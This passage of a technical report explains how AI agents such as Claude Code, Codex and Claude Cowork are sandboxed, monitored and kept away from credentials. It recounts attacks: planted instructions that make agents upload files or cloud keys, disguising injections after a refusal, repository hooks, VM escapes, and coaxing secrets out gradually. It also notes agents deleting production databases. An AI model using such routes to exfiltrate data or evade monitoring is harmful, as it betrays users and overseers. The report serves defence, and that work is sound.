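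By default, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. It can read almost everything on the computer. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that this includes `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys, and `~/.ssh`, which holds keys for logging in to other machines. Broad read access prevents many failures because commands need to read programs and libraries from many places, but few commands need those keys. Users have to block access to the keys explicitly.

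When a sandboxed command starts another program, the operating system applies the same limits to that program. This matters for commands such as `python3 setup.py`, whose effects an approver can't see. The kernel checks every file the script tries to open. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that checks inside the agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts, but can't track it once it launches another program. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to launch a forbidden one.

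The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow the user's permission rules instead. The University of Vermont notes in its guide that the sandbox doesn't govern the Read tool. Claude can therefore still read a file that a user has blocked only in the sandbox settings. A permission rule that denies reading the file applies to both the Read tool and shell commands, because Claude Code also enforces such rules in the sandbox.

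### How commands reach the network

On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections with no link to the user's network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections by default. On both systems, commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that makes connections on their behalf. Claude Code runs the proxy outside the sandbox and sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` to direct commands to it. The proxy checks the requested hostname against an allowlist, which starts empty. When a command first requests a new host, Claude Code normally prompts the user to allow or deny it.

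The environment variables wouldn't be enough without the blocked connections. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that relied on such variables. It pointed them at a dead address and placed fake copies of remote-login programs where commands would find them before the real ones. Ordinary tools failed to connect, as intended, but any program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. In the current version, Codex runs network-restricted commands under a separate Windows account, and the Windows firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account.

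### One command that runs and one that fails

A developer asks Claude to refresh the exchange rates that a project uses in its tests, and has already allowed the host that publishes them. Claude writes:

`bash scripts/update-rates.sh`

Claude Code starts the script in the sandbox without prompting the developer. The script starts `curl`, which inherits the sandbox's limits and requests the rates through the proxy set in the environment variable. The host is on the allowlist, so the proxy connects to it. `curl` then saves the rates in the project folder, where the kernel allows it to write. If somebody had hidden a line in the script to change the developer's shell settings, the kernel would have blocked that change and still allowed the download.

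The `psql` command that deleted trial customers in the earlier example would fail in this sandbox. Most database programs ignore the proxy variables and try to connect directly. On Linux this fails with an error such as "Network is unreachable", so the database never receives the `DELETE`. A deletion from the staging copy would fail the same way, even if the user had put its host on the allowlist.

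The deletion may still go ahead, because Claude can ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. The user decides whether to allow the retry in manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. If the user has written a rule that always allows `psql`, the retry runs without a prompt. The user can turn off these retries with strict sandbox mode.

The request that deleted PocketOS's database would be harder to stop, because the agent sent it with `curl`, which does use the proxy. A developer who had allowed Railway's host for ordinary work would have allowed the deletion too. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish a request to add a domain from one to delete a disk.

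### Why each limit needs the other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the sandbox, argues that file limits and network limits work only together. If the sandbox limits files but not the network, an agent acting on planted instructions can run a command that reads the developer's SSH key and sends it to the attacker.

If the sandbox limits the network but not files, a command can't send the key directly, but it can add a line to `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands that the Mac's default shell runs whenever it starts. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox and sends the key. A command could also rewrite Claude Code's settings to give itself more access.

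Similar files exist inside the project folder, where commands need to write, so the sandbox also protects some files there. These include Claude Code's settings, the editor's settings and git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. To exempt any one of these files, users have to turn off all the file limits.

A sandbox can't protect the project's ordinary code this way, because the agent's job is to change that code. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that an agent can change a build script that a person or another tool later runs with full access. Somebody still has to read the change before the script runs, so the sandbox doesn't replace code review.

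### Fewer permission prompts

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The company hasn't published the number of sessions or how it made the comparison, and its engineers may do different work from its customers.

The reduction in permission prompts measures convenience. A user who turned off every prompt and had no sandbox would see a 100% reduction and have no protection. To measure security, Anthropic would need to report how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, or how many attacks succeeded with and without it. *Beyond permission prompts* describes the reduction as safe but reports neither measurement.

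Fewer prompts could improve security indirectly if people read the remaining ones more carefully. The remaining prompts are also more likely to matter, because many of them concern a new host or a command that has to run outside the sandbox. But in Anthropic's experiment, even paid testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so this benefit is probably small.

Some of the permission prompts that the sandbox removes protected files. With the sandbox on, Claude can delete files in the project folder without asking. Claude Code still asks about deletions that target critical locations, but this doesn't protect a day of uncommitted work in the project. Developers can recover files they have committed to git, unless the agent has also damaged the git history.

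### When the user delivers the attack

A sandbox can stop some attacks that a check on the user's wishes can't, as the phishing exercise of February 2026 shows. An employee ran a prompt that a colleague had emailed, and Claude sent Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of Anthropic's 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so we can't infer how often other prompts would work.

Anthropic's model-level defences mostly depend on what the user wants. Here the user, an employee, had pasted in the instruction without understanding it, so Claude was doing what its user had asked. The auto mode classifier would have the same problem, because the request was in the user's own messages. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It didn't test this with any contractors, though, and some would probably have questioned a step that sent keys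 to a stranger.

A model can also apply rules that don't depend on consent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the automatic reviewer for Codex refuses actions it rates as critical risks, while users can authorise some high-risk ones. A rule against sending credentials to unknown addresses might have caught this attack, but the reviewer could have missed the danger among routine steps.

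The operating system enforces limits whether or not the request is reasonable. Anthropic concludes that two limits would have worked: denying the agent access to the credentials file and blocking the outgoing request. Its sandbox can do both, but not with the default settings. The table assumes that the user is in manual mode and has turned on the sandbox but changed no other settings.

| Step in the attack | Default result | Setting that stops it |
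|---|---|---|
| Read the credentials file | Allowed | A permission rule that denies reading it |
| Send the contents to a new host | The user decides | A strict allowlist, which refuses without asking |
| Try again outside the sandbox | The user decides | Strict sandbox mode |

The default protection therefore depends on the person who has just fallen for the email. A prompt about an unfamiliar host might alert them, but they have already agreed to run the whole task. A company can apply the stricter settings centrally so that employees can't relax them. The allowlist must also leave out any service through which an attacker could receive the stolen file, as happened with Claude Cowork.

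After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, and someone pointed out that internal agents read Slack too. Staff then added distinctive text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Project settings that ran too early

An attacker doesn't need to mislead the model if Claude Code itself runs the attacker's command. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything.

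In the simplest case, the attacker adds a Claude Code settings file to a repository. The file defines a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a particular moment. A developer downloads the repository to review a pull request and starts Claude Code in its folder. Claude Code would read the settings and run the hook before prompting the developer to confirm that they trusted the folder. The sandbox couldn't have contained the hook, because hooks run outside it with the user's full access.

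Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the trust prompt before it reads or runs the project's settings. Anthropic advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's machine.

The fix lets users choose by answering a prompt, but a developer who trusts every folder out of habit will still run the hook. Settings in a trusted repository can also weaken the sandbox, for example by listing commands that should run outside it. Before version 2.1.285, they could also restore unsandboxed retries that a user had turned off. An administrator can now lock the sandbox, for example by disabling these retries for the whole company, and Claude Code then ignores repository settings that would loosen it.

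### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents. The team assumes that an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads, such as a repository or a reply from a tool.

| Control | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known destinations | Theft of secrets and source code; remote control of the machine |
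| Block writes outside the workspace | Planting commands in files that run automatically; replacing a program such as `python` with a malicious copy |
| Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Adding hooks or tools that run outside the sandbox; leaving instructions for later sessions |

NVIDIA lets users approve exceptions for ordinary files outside the workspace, but not for the agent's configuration files, which people have to edit by hand. Otherwise, a single malicious hook in a shared repository could affect everyone who downloads it, as in the folder-trust flaw.

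Claude Code's sandbox implements most of this when it is on. However, the list of protected files in Anthropic's documentation doesn't include `CLAUDE.md`, the file that holds a project's standing instructions to Claude. NVIDIA names it as one of the files an attacker could use to steer an agent for a long time. But protecting it would stop Claude from updating its own project notes.

The two companies also differ on approvals. NVIDIA recommends asking for approval of every connection that breaks the rules and considers it inadequate to ask once and then allow repeats. In Claude Code, a user who answers "Yes" to a new host allows it for the rest of the session. Auto mode is closer to NVIDIA's recommendation, because the classifier approves hosts for one command at a time. But asking a person every time would make approval fatigue worse.

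NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, blocking reads outside the workspace. That is reasonable as long as the network limit holds, since a command that reads a key but can't send it anywhere does little harm. NVIDIA also recommends restricting DNS lookups, because a command can hide stolen data in the host name it looks up and so send it to an attacker who runs the DNS server for that name. Claude Code's proxy checks each name against the allowlist before looking it up, which prevents this for unapproved names.

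### Defaults in OpenAI's Codex

Codex uses the same mechanisms as Claude Code on macOS and Linux, but OpenAI's *Sandbox* says the Codex sandbox is on by default. Codex may also begin in a read-only mode until the user agrees to trust the folder.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Files that commands can read | Almost all | Almost all |
| Files that commands can change | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
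| The project's git data | Hooks and configuration protected | All read-only |
| Network | Each new host needs approval | Off; commands that need it require approval |
| Windows without WSL2 | No sandbox | Own sandbox |

The Claude Code column, apart from its first row, applies once the user has turned the sandbox on in manual mode.

A new user is safer with Codex, because its limits apply even if the user doesn't know about them. Codex also makes git data read-only, which protects the project's history but means that even saving a commit requires permission to leave the sandbox.

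Once a user turns on network access in Codex, its commands can contact any address unless the user also turns on the proxy that applies an allowlist, which is a separate feature and is off by default. In Claude Code's sandbox, turning off the file limits leaves the network limits in place, and commands still have to go through a proxy. A company that needs its agents to download packages has to configure both products carefully.

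Claude Code and Codex can also differ in what they do when the limits can't be enforced. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, so a developer who overlooks the warning may believe the limits are on. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. With OpenAI's newer permission profiles, which are still in beta, Codex on macOS by default doesn't run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits.

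These profiles can also hide files that match a pattern, such as all files ending in `.env`, which often contain passwords. On Linux, Codex may have to search for matching files before it starts the sandbox, and the user sets how many folders deep it looks. A password file below that depth may remain readable.

### Exceptions for everyday work

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox's performance overhead as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. The bigger drawback is that the sandbox blocks access that ordinary development work needs.

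| Work | Why it fails | Usual exception | What the exception allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing packages | The host isn't on the allowlist | Allow the host | Any request to that host |
| Testing against a database | The database program doesn't use the proxy | Run the test script outside the sandbox | Anything the script does |
| Building containers | Docker doesn't work in the sandbox | Run Docker outside the sandbox | Anything Docker can do |
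| Deploying with Terraform on a Mac | Terraform may be unable to verify the server's identity | Run Terraform outside the sandbox | Changes made with the user's stored credentials |

Developers can often choose a narrower exception. If a tool only needs to write to one more folder, they can allow writes to that folder and keep the tool in the sandbox. When a command has to run outside the sandbox, they can exclude only that specific command, such as `docker compose`, and keep other Docker commands inside.

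Even a narrow exception to the sandbox can expose far more than intended. `docker compose` starts containers according to a file in the project folder, and Claude can edit that file. It could give a container access to the developer's home folder and then run the permitted command. Claude could also edit a test script that is allowed to run outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore suggests a rule that makes Claude Code ask before each run of such a script, and tells users to read the script when the prompt appears, although this brings back the prompts that the sandbox was meant to remove.

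OpenAI's administrators require its engineers to run Codex in a sandbox, but let it run some commands outside the sandbox without approval (OpenAI, 2026). These include `kubectl get`, which lists the contents of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. OpenAI allows it because engineers need it for debugging and it doesn't change anything. But it can still leak secrets, such as stored passwords, if the engineer's account has permission to read them.

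Deployment needs the widest exceptions to the sandbox, because the agent has to connect to production with credentials that can change it. The sandbox is therefore weakest for the commands that could harm customers most. A company can avoid these exceptions by leaving deployment to a release pipeline that applies only approved changes.

Claude Code can make these exceptions because its main process runs outside the sandbox and determines whether to apply the limits to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command without the limits.

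## Running the agent's code in a virtual machine: Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released in early 2026, is an agent for office work such as sorting files and drafting reports. Most of its users aren't programmers, so Anthropic couldn't expect them to judge whether a command should run outside a sandbox. Instead, it put the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one (the host).

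### What containers, gVisor and virtual machines share with the host

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections, but every container on a machine uses the host's kernel, as do commands in Claude Code's sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, therefore puts containers in the same class as bubblewrap and Seatbelt. A flaw in how the kernel handles a system call (a program's request to the kernel) can give the program control of the host, and a single such flaw is enough for an escape, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026).

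gVisor is open-source software that puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, reimplements Linux's functions in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. The gVisor project gives the example of a program that asks for its own process number. The Sentry looks the number up in its own table and answers, so the request never reaches the host's kernel. For some other requests the Sentry has to make a system call of its own, but it never passes on the program's call. An attacker has to break both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

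A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A program called the hypervisor controls what the guest can reach on the host. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to break the hypervisor, or the host software that supports it, to escape the virtual machine.

| | What it shares with the host | What must fail for damage to reach the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
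| Container | The whole kernel | The host's kernel | Little |
| gVisor | A small set of system calls | The Sentry and the host's kernel | Slower system calls; some Linux features missing |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and simulated devices | The hypervisor or its supporting software, often after the guest kernel | Reserved memory and a full boot |

The gVisor project calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but its *Security Model* cautions that they aren't automatically safer than gVisor. The code that simulates a virtual machine's devices can be more complicated than a system call, and it often runs on the host without a sandbox of its own.

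How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. With one connection per response, the added delay is at most 1% of the model's response time. Programs that make many system calls slow down more.

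None of the three stops a program from sending out a folder's contents if the sandbox's configuration gives it access to the folder and a network connection. The program can do this without compromising any kernel.

### Temporary containers in claude.ai

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, the code that Claude writes runs in a gVisor container on the company's servers. The container's files last for one session. A destructive command can ruin those files, but it doesn't run on the user's computer. Anthropic mostly had to protect its own servers, and its customers from each other, so its work before launch went largely into familiar problems such as network configuration and authentication between internal services.

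The drawback is that Claude can't work directly on the user's files. Someone who wants help with a folder of 600 scanned invoices has to upload them and then download the results. Cowork was meant to do that kind of work where the files already are.

### Cowork's first design

Suppose an office manager asks Cowork to rename those invoices by date. In the first design, Cowork started a virtual machine using Apple's virtualization software on a Mac, or Microsoft's on Windows. It then mounted the invoice folder and the `.claude` folder, making them available inside the virtual machine. Claude's renaming script ran on the virtual machine's own Linux kernel. According to Anthropic, nothing else on the host was visible, so a script that searched for the manager's tax records wouldn't have found them.

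The manager's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords. The virtual machine received only a session token with reduced permissions. Anthropic can revoke this token separately from the manager's own, so it can cut off a hijacked session without logging the manager out.

The agent loop, the runtime that drives the agent, also ran inside the virtual machine. Unlike Claude Code, Cowork had no process outside it that could lift the limits for a command, so neither a planted instruction nor a tired user could cause an exception.

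Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in the design. Four depended on the guest kernel. Anthropic enforced the other two outside it, so they would still hold if the agent gained root (full administrator) access inside the virtual machine.

### Why users can't grant exceptions

Anthropic gives `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` as an example of a command that an office worker can't judge. The command deletes every file whose name ends in `.tmp` in the current folder and all its subfolders. A user who understood that would also have to know which folder was current and whether any program still needed the files.

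Anthropic concludes that administrators should set an absolute boundary wherever approving exceptions requires knowledge the typical user lacks. The user still decides which folder to connect, but they can usually make that decision because it concerns their own documents.

The company justified Claude Code's prompts by arguing that developers are "highly likely to have the expertise" to evaluate a command. In its later experiment, most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command, which weakens this argument. Developers would also benefit from a fixed boundary, although it would block more of their ordinary work.

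### Damage inside a mounted folder

A virtual machine doesn't protect the folder that the user has connected to it. If Claude misunderstands "remove the duplicates", it can delete the only signed copy of a contract while every isolation mechanism works. Cowork therefore offers three ways to mount a folder:

| Mount option | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Read every file and send the contents to any permitted address |
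| Read and write, without deleting | Also create and change files |
| Read and write | Also delete files |

Read-only access is enough for summarizing the invoices, and the no-delete option suits a task that adds new reports to a folder. However, overwriting a contract with a blank page destroys its contents, just as deleting it would. Unless the no-delete option also keeps old versions, which Anthropic doesn't mention, users still need a backup outside the mounted folder.

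Cowork also asks the user before permanently deleting a file, whatever the permission mode, according to *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from Harmonic Security, which sells security products for AI. Most people can judge a request to delete a contract if the prompt names the file.

A symlink is a file that points to another location, and one inside the mounted invoice folder could point to the user's private keys. If Cowork checked the path before following the link, it would approve a path inside the folder and then open a file outside it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to follow links before checking paths. Companies can also restrict which folders their employees may connect.

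Anthropic warns that planted instructions saved in a mounted folder may reach the agent again each time it starts. Discarding the virtual machine after a session doesn't remove them, because the folder is stored on the host.

### Moving the agent loop and local tools to the host

When everything ran inside the virtual machine, any startup failure made Cowork unusable, and Claude couldn't even help the user find the cause. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still talk to the user, read files and fetch web pages, but shell commands return "workspace unavailable".

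Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's computer that give the agent extra tools. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when Anthropic updated the virtual machine. Some could never have run inside it because they had to communicate with other programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install, and administrators can disable them.

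| Component | First design | After the moves | Main limit after the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and Claude's code | Virtual machine | Virtual machine | The virtual machine's file and network limits |
| Agent loop and built-in file tools | Virtual machine | Host | Permission checks in the Claude application |
| Local MCP servers | Virtual machine | Host | Administrators' choice of which servers to allow |

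Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still confines any code Claude runs. That is true of the code, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that the file tools now run on the host, where the application checks whether each file is in a connected folder. A mistake in that check could expose any file the user can open, whereas in the first design it would have exposed only what the virtual machine could access. The boundary for file tools therefore depends on software Anthropic wrote itself, and the company advises being wary of custom components.

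The change is larger for local MCP servers. A malicious server inside the virtual machine could have reached the mounted folders, but on the host it can use whatever the user's account allows.

### A leak through a permitted address

Code in the virtual machine could contact only the addresses on an allowlist. The list included `api.anthropic.com`, which programs use to access Anthropic's models, because Cowork couldn't work without it. That address also accepts file uploads, and each file goes into the account that owns the API key sent with the request.

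Two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could exploit this. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and asks Claude to analyse them using a file from elsewhere. The file contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude follows the instructions and uploads a loan estimate, which includes partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's account. Cowork never asks the user for approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test.

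The proxy that enforced the allowlist worked as Anthropic had written it. It compared the destination with the list, found a match and let the request through. The table compares three requests under the original proxy and under the one that replaced it for traffic to Anthropic:

| Request | Original check | Check after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| To Anthropic, with the session's own token | Allowed | Allowed |
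| To Anthropic, with the attacker's key | Allowed | Refused |
| To an address that isn't on the list | Refused | Refused |

Keeping the user's credentials in the keychain made no difference, because the attacker had supplied the only credential that the upload needed.

Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that permitting an address permits every function available there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. When Anthropic allowed its own address so that Cowork could use the model, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Similarly, if an agent needs a site only for downloads but the site also lets people publish files, giving the agent an account there gives it a way to send data out.

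Anthropic already knew about the weakness because the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in claude.ai on 25 October 2025, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that it shouldn't have. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic still hadn't fixed the flaw when it released Cowork.

Anthropic later wrote that defences in the model couldn't have helped, since there was "nothing anomalous" for them to catch. Rehberger's experience suggests that this is overstated. After his first success, Claude refused his planted instructions for some time, apparently because a visible API key looked suspicious, and he had to disguise the attack to make it work reliably. However, an attacker can keep trying until the model misses the attack.

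### Checking whose account receives the data

Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's fix is similar. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to Anthropic's address and forwards only those that carry the session's own token. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from somewhere else, which would have been another way around the allowlist.

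Anthropic put this proxy in the virtual machine because, on its servers, a request from Cowork looked the same as one from any other customer's program. An upload with the attacker's key appeared to be the attacker storing a file in their own account. The evidence that the request came from somebody else's session was available only inside the virtual machine.

Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, code that becomes root there could presumably change or bypass it, unless something on the host also checks the traffic. The new check also covers only Anthropic's address. A company that allows another service where outsiders can have accounts needs a similar check for that service or has to accept the risk.

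### Flaws around the virtual machine

In July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI reported that the Mac version of Cowork shared the Mac's entire file system with the virtual machine, not just the connected folders that Anthropic had described. Only the virtual machine's root account could see the Mac's full file system. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that the researchers used a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to become root, after which the agent could read and change files across the Mac. The researchers estimated that the problem affected about 500,000 users.

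Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a working exploit for the guest kernel on 5% of days and for the hypervisor on 1%. If the two are independent, attackers have both, and can escape, on 0.05% of days, or one in 2,000. With the whole disk mounted, they need only the guest kernel exploit, so they can escape on one day in 20.

The researchers recommended sharing only the connected folders, or at least mounting the rest of the disk read-only. Read-only mounting would stop changes to the host but would still expose its secrets. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix, although Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem.

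Two other reports concern attackers who can already run code on the user's computer. The security company Armadin found that such an attacker could send commands to the Windows version's virtual machine as root and turn off its network limits. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't consider this a security issue because the attacker needs that access first. An attacker needs similar access to exploit a flaw in the Mac version, recorded in *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Cowork started the virtual machine without checking whether anyone had altered its disk image.

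Anthropic's condition is a fair reason to rank these two flaws below the leak, which needed only a document. An intruder on the host can usually read the user's files anyway. But the intruder could still use the virtual machine to work where the company's security software can't detect them.

These cases mostly support Anthropic's view that custom parts fail before standard ones. The hypervisor was not breached in any of them, while the proxy, the shared disk and the image check, which did fail, were built by Anthropic. However, the Accomplish AI attack also needed a flaw in the Linux kernel, which is a widely used standard component.

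### From the user's computer to the cloud

Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg says Cowork's users disliked the virtual machine's effect on their disk space, battery life and performance, in a statement reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026). They also disliked that work stopped when they closed their laptops. Cowork now runs both the agent loop and the code on Anthropic's servers by default. Since 6 October 2026, customers on individual plans haven't been able to start new Cowork tasks locally, though companies with existing installations still can.

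Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes giving each session its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The proxy that limits network traffic is outside the sandbox, so code inside can't reconfigure it. Every token in the sandbox expires within hours.

Claude can still change files in connected folders, because the desktop application reads and writes them for it. A mistaken edit does the same damage as when the folder was mounted. The files that Claude opens now also go to Anthropic's servers, which some companies may not allow.

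### What security software can't see

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their employees' computers. It monitors which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact, and it can alert an analyst to anything suspicious. A virtual machine appears to EDR software as a single hypervisor process, so isolating the agent from the host also prevents the software from inspecting what the agent does.

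Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If a company collects its logs every hour, an attacker may have a confidential file for up to an hour before an analyst can learn that Claude uploaded it. The logs can't stop the upload, but they help the company establish which files it lost and perhaps find the document that carried the attacker's instructions.

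In June 2026, Cowork's activity appeared in neither the audit logs nor the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how employees use Claude. Since 26 August, Enterprise customers have been able to retrieve full transcripts of Cowork sessions through the Compliance API, although Harmonic Security found that the audit log still contained no Cowork events. Harmonic's guide recommends enabling the Compliance API before employees start using Cowork, because the activity record doesn't cover anything that happened before the API was enabled.

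A sandbox can isolate code and still let its operator see some of what happens inside. gVisor, for example, has a monitoring feature that can help detect an intrusion inside a container. When Cowork runs in the cloud, though, Anthropic operates the sandbox, and the customer's EDR can't observe work on another company's servers.

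## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

Isolation can keep an agent's code away from the rest of a computer, but an agent that works on a company's cloud systems has to send them requests, which they accept only with a valid credential. The company has to decide whose credential the agent uses, how long it stays valid and whether the agent ever holds it.

### An agent that can propose a change but not apply it

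In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, outlines a design for agents that change infrastructure. The agent can write a change and preview its effects, but it doesn't have the separate permission needed to apply it, so the change goes through the same review and release pipeline as a person's.

Suppose Maria, the engineer in the earlier example, asks such an agent to double the storage of a customer database. The company describes its servers and databases in text files, in a repository called `infra`. The Terraform program reads these files. Its `plan` command lists what would change, and `apply` makes the changes. The names, times and token lifetimes in the table are invented.

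| Step | Who acts | What the credential permits | Lifetime | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the files | Agent, for Maria | Reading `infra` | 10 minutes | `14:02 infra-agent for maria, task 881: read infra` |
| Save the edit | Agent, for Maria | Writing to the agent's own branches | 5 minutes | `14:06 infra-agent for maria, task 881: push agent/881` |
| Preview the change | Agent, for Maria | Starting the plan job | 5 minutes | `14:07 infra-agent for maria, task 881: start plan` |
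| Open a pull request | Agent, for Maria | Opening pull requests in `infra` | 5 minutes | `14:11 infra-agent for maria, task 881: open request 340` |
| Approve it | Tom, a colleague | Approving changes to `infra` | His login session | `15:20 tom: approve request 340, version 7c1e` |
| Apply it | Release pipeline | Changing this database | 15 minutes | `15:21 release-pipeline: apply request 340, version 7c1e` |

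If the agent tries to run `apply` itself, it gets no token, and the log records a refusal. Somebody should look into refusals, because they may mean that the agent has misunderstood its task or that an attacker is directing it.

The Terraform plan job, which previews changes, needs its own read-only credential. The job runs in the company's pipeline on files that the agent has just edited, and Terraform files can make the job start other programs. If it used the same credential as `apply`, the agent could change production by requesting a preview.

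### Whose identity the agent uses

The agent could act under Maria's login, under its own identity, or under both at once. Under both, it can take only the actions that both identities permit. The agent's own identity can also read the payroll system's configuration, because the agent sometimes works for the payroll team.

| | Maria's login | Agent's own identity | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
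| Propose a change to `infra` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approve a colleague's change | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Read the payroll configuration | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Name in the log | Maria | Agent | Both |

The combined identity prevents two problems. If the agent used Maria's login, it could approve changes. If it had only its own identity, Maria could use it to read files she isn't allowed to open, as users could with the office assistant in Goel's scenario.

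Thakker recommends the combined identity when an agent does a task for one person. An agent that works for the whole business should run under its own identity, because no single person's permissions fit the job. His example is an agent that sorts support tickets, which can read the queue but can change only each ticket's routing and labels.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of agent assessments by the company's AI Red Team. Several of the agents held individual users' credentials but responded to anyone on the internal network, so any employee could use a colleague's access. NVIDIA recommends limiting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person asking. The combined identity is stricter, because matching permissions alone would still let Maria's agent approve changes, as Maria can.

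The stricter rule takes more work because the company has to maintain a list of permissions for each agent as well as each employee, and its services have to handle tokens that name two parties.

### Short-lived credentials and credential proxies

Secrets can leak from an agent's environment in many ways. NVIDIA's testers found tokens in git repositories, `.env` files, environment variables and shell history. When network limits stopped the testers from sending data out directly, they could often get the agent to reveal credentials in its chat replies. They did this gradually, having it run ordinary-looking tasks that failed and then leading it to "discover" that a secret was the cause.

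A short-lived credential limits how long a stolen secret is useful. If stolen at a random moment, a token that lasts ten minutes works for another five minutes on average, while a key that lasts a year works for another six months. The shorter lifetime helps most when somebody finds the secret later, for instance in an old log. It helps much less if the thief's program acts immediately. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, took nine seconds. An intruder who stays in the agent's environment can also take each new token as it arrives.

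Many systems also issue a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new short-lived tokens. Thakker calls a refresh token kept in the same environment "a long-lived secret by another name", because whoever steals it can keep obtaining new tokens. He recommends tying each token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere.

A credential proxy adds the secret to requests after they leave the agent, so the agent never has a secret it could print or upload. Some services accept only a permanent key, and for those Thakker considers a proxy the only way to keep the key out of the agent. But a permanent key stolen from the proxy works until the company revokes it. The strongest designs therefore use a proxy that obtains short-lived tokens.

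### One request through the proxy

At 14:11 Maria's agent sends a request to open a pull request on the company's git server. The request contains no credential and goes to the proxy first.

1. **Identify the agent.** The connection carries a certificate that the company issued to this agent's container when task 881 began. The proxy looks up the task and finds that Maria started it. It doesn't rely on anything the model writes about who it is or whom it works for.
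2. **Check the action and destination.** The rules allow this agent to open pull requests in `infra`. They don't allow it to merge one, although that request would go to the same server.
3. **Obtain a narrow token.** The proxy asks the company's identity service for a token that can open pull requests in `infra` for five minutes. The service issues it only if both Maria and the agent have that permission.
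4. **Attach the token.** The proxy removes any credential already in the request, adds the new token and forwards the request to the server.
5. **Record the call.** The proxy writes the log entry and returns the server's reply to the agent without the token.

Removing other credentials in the fourth step matters because an attacker may supply one, as in the Cowork leak.

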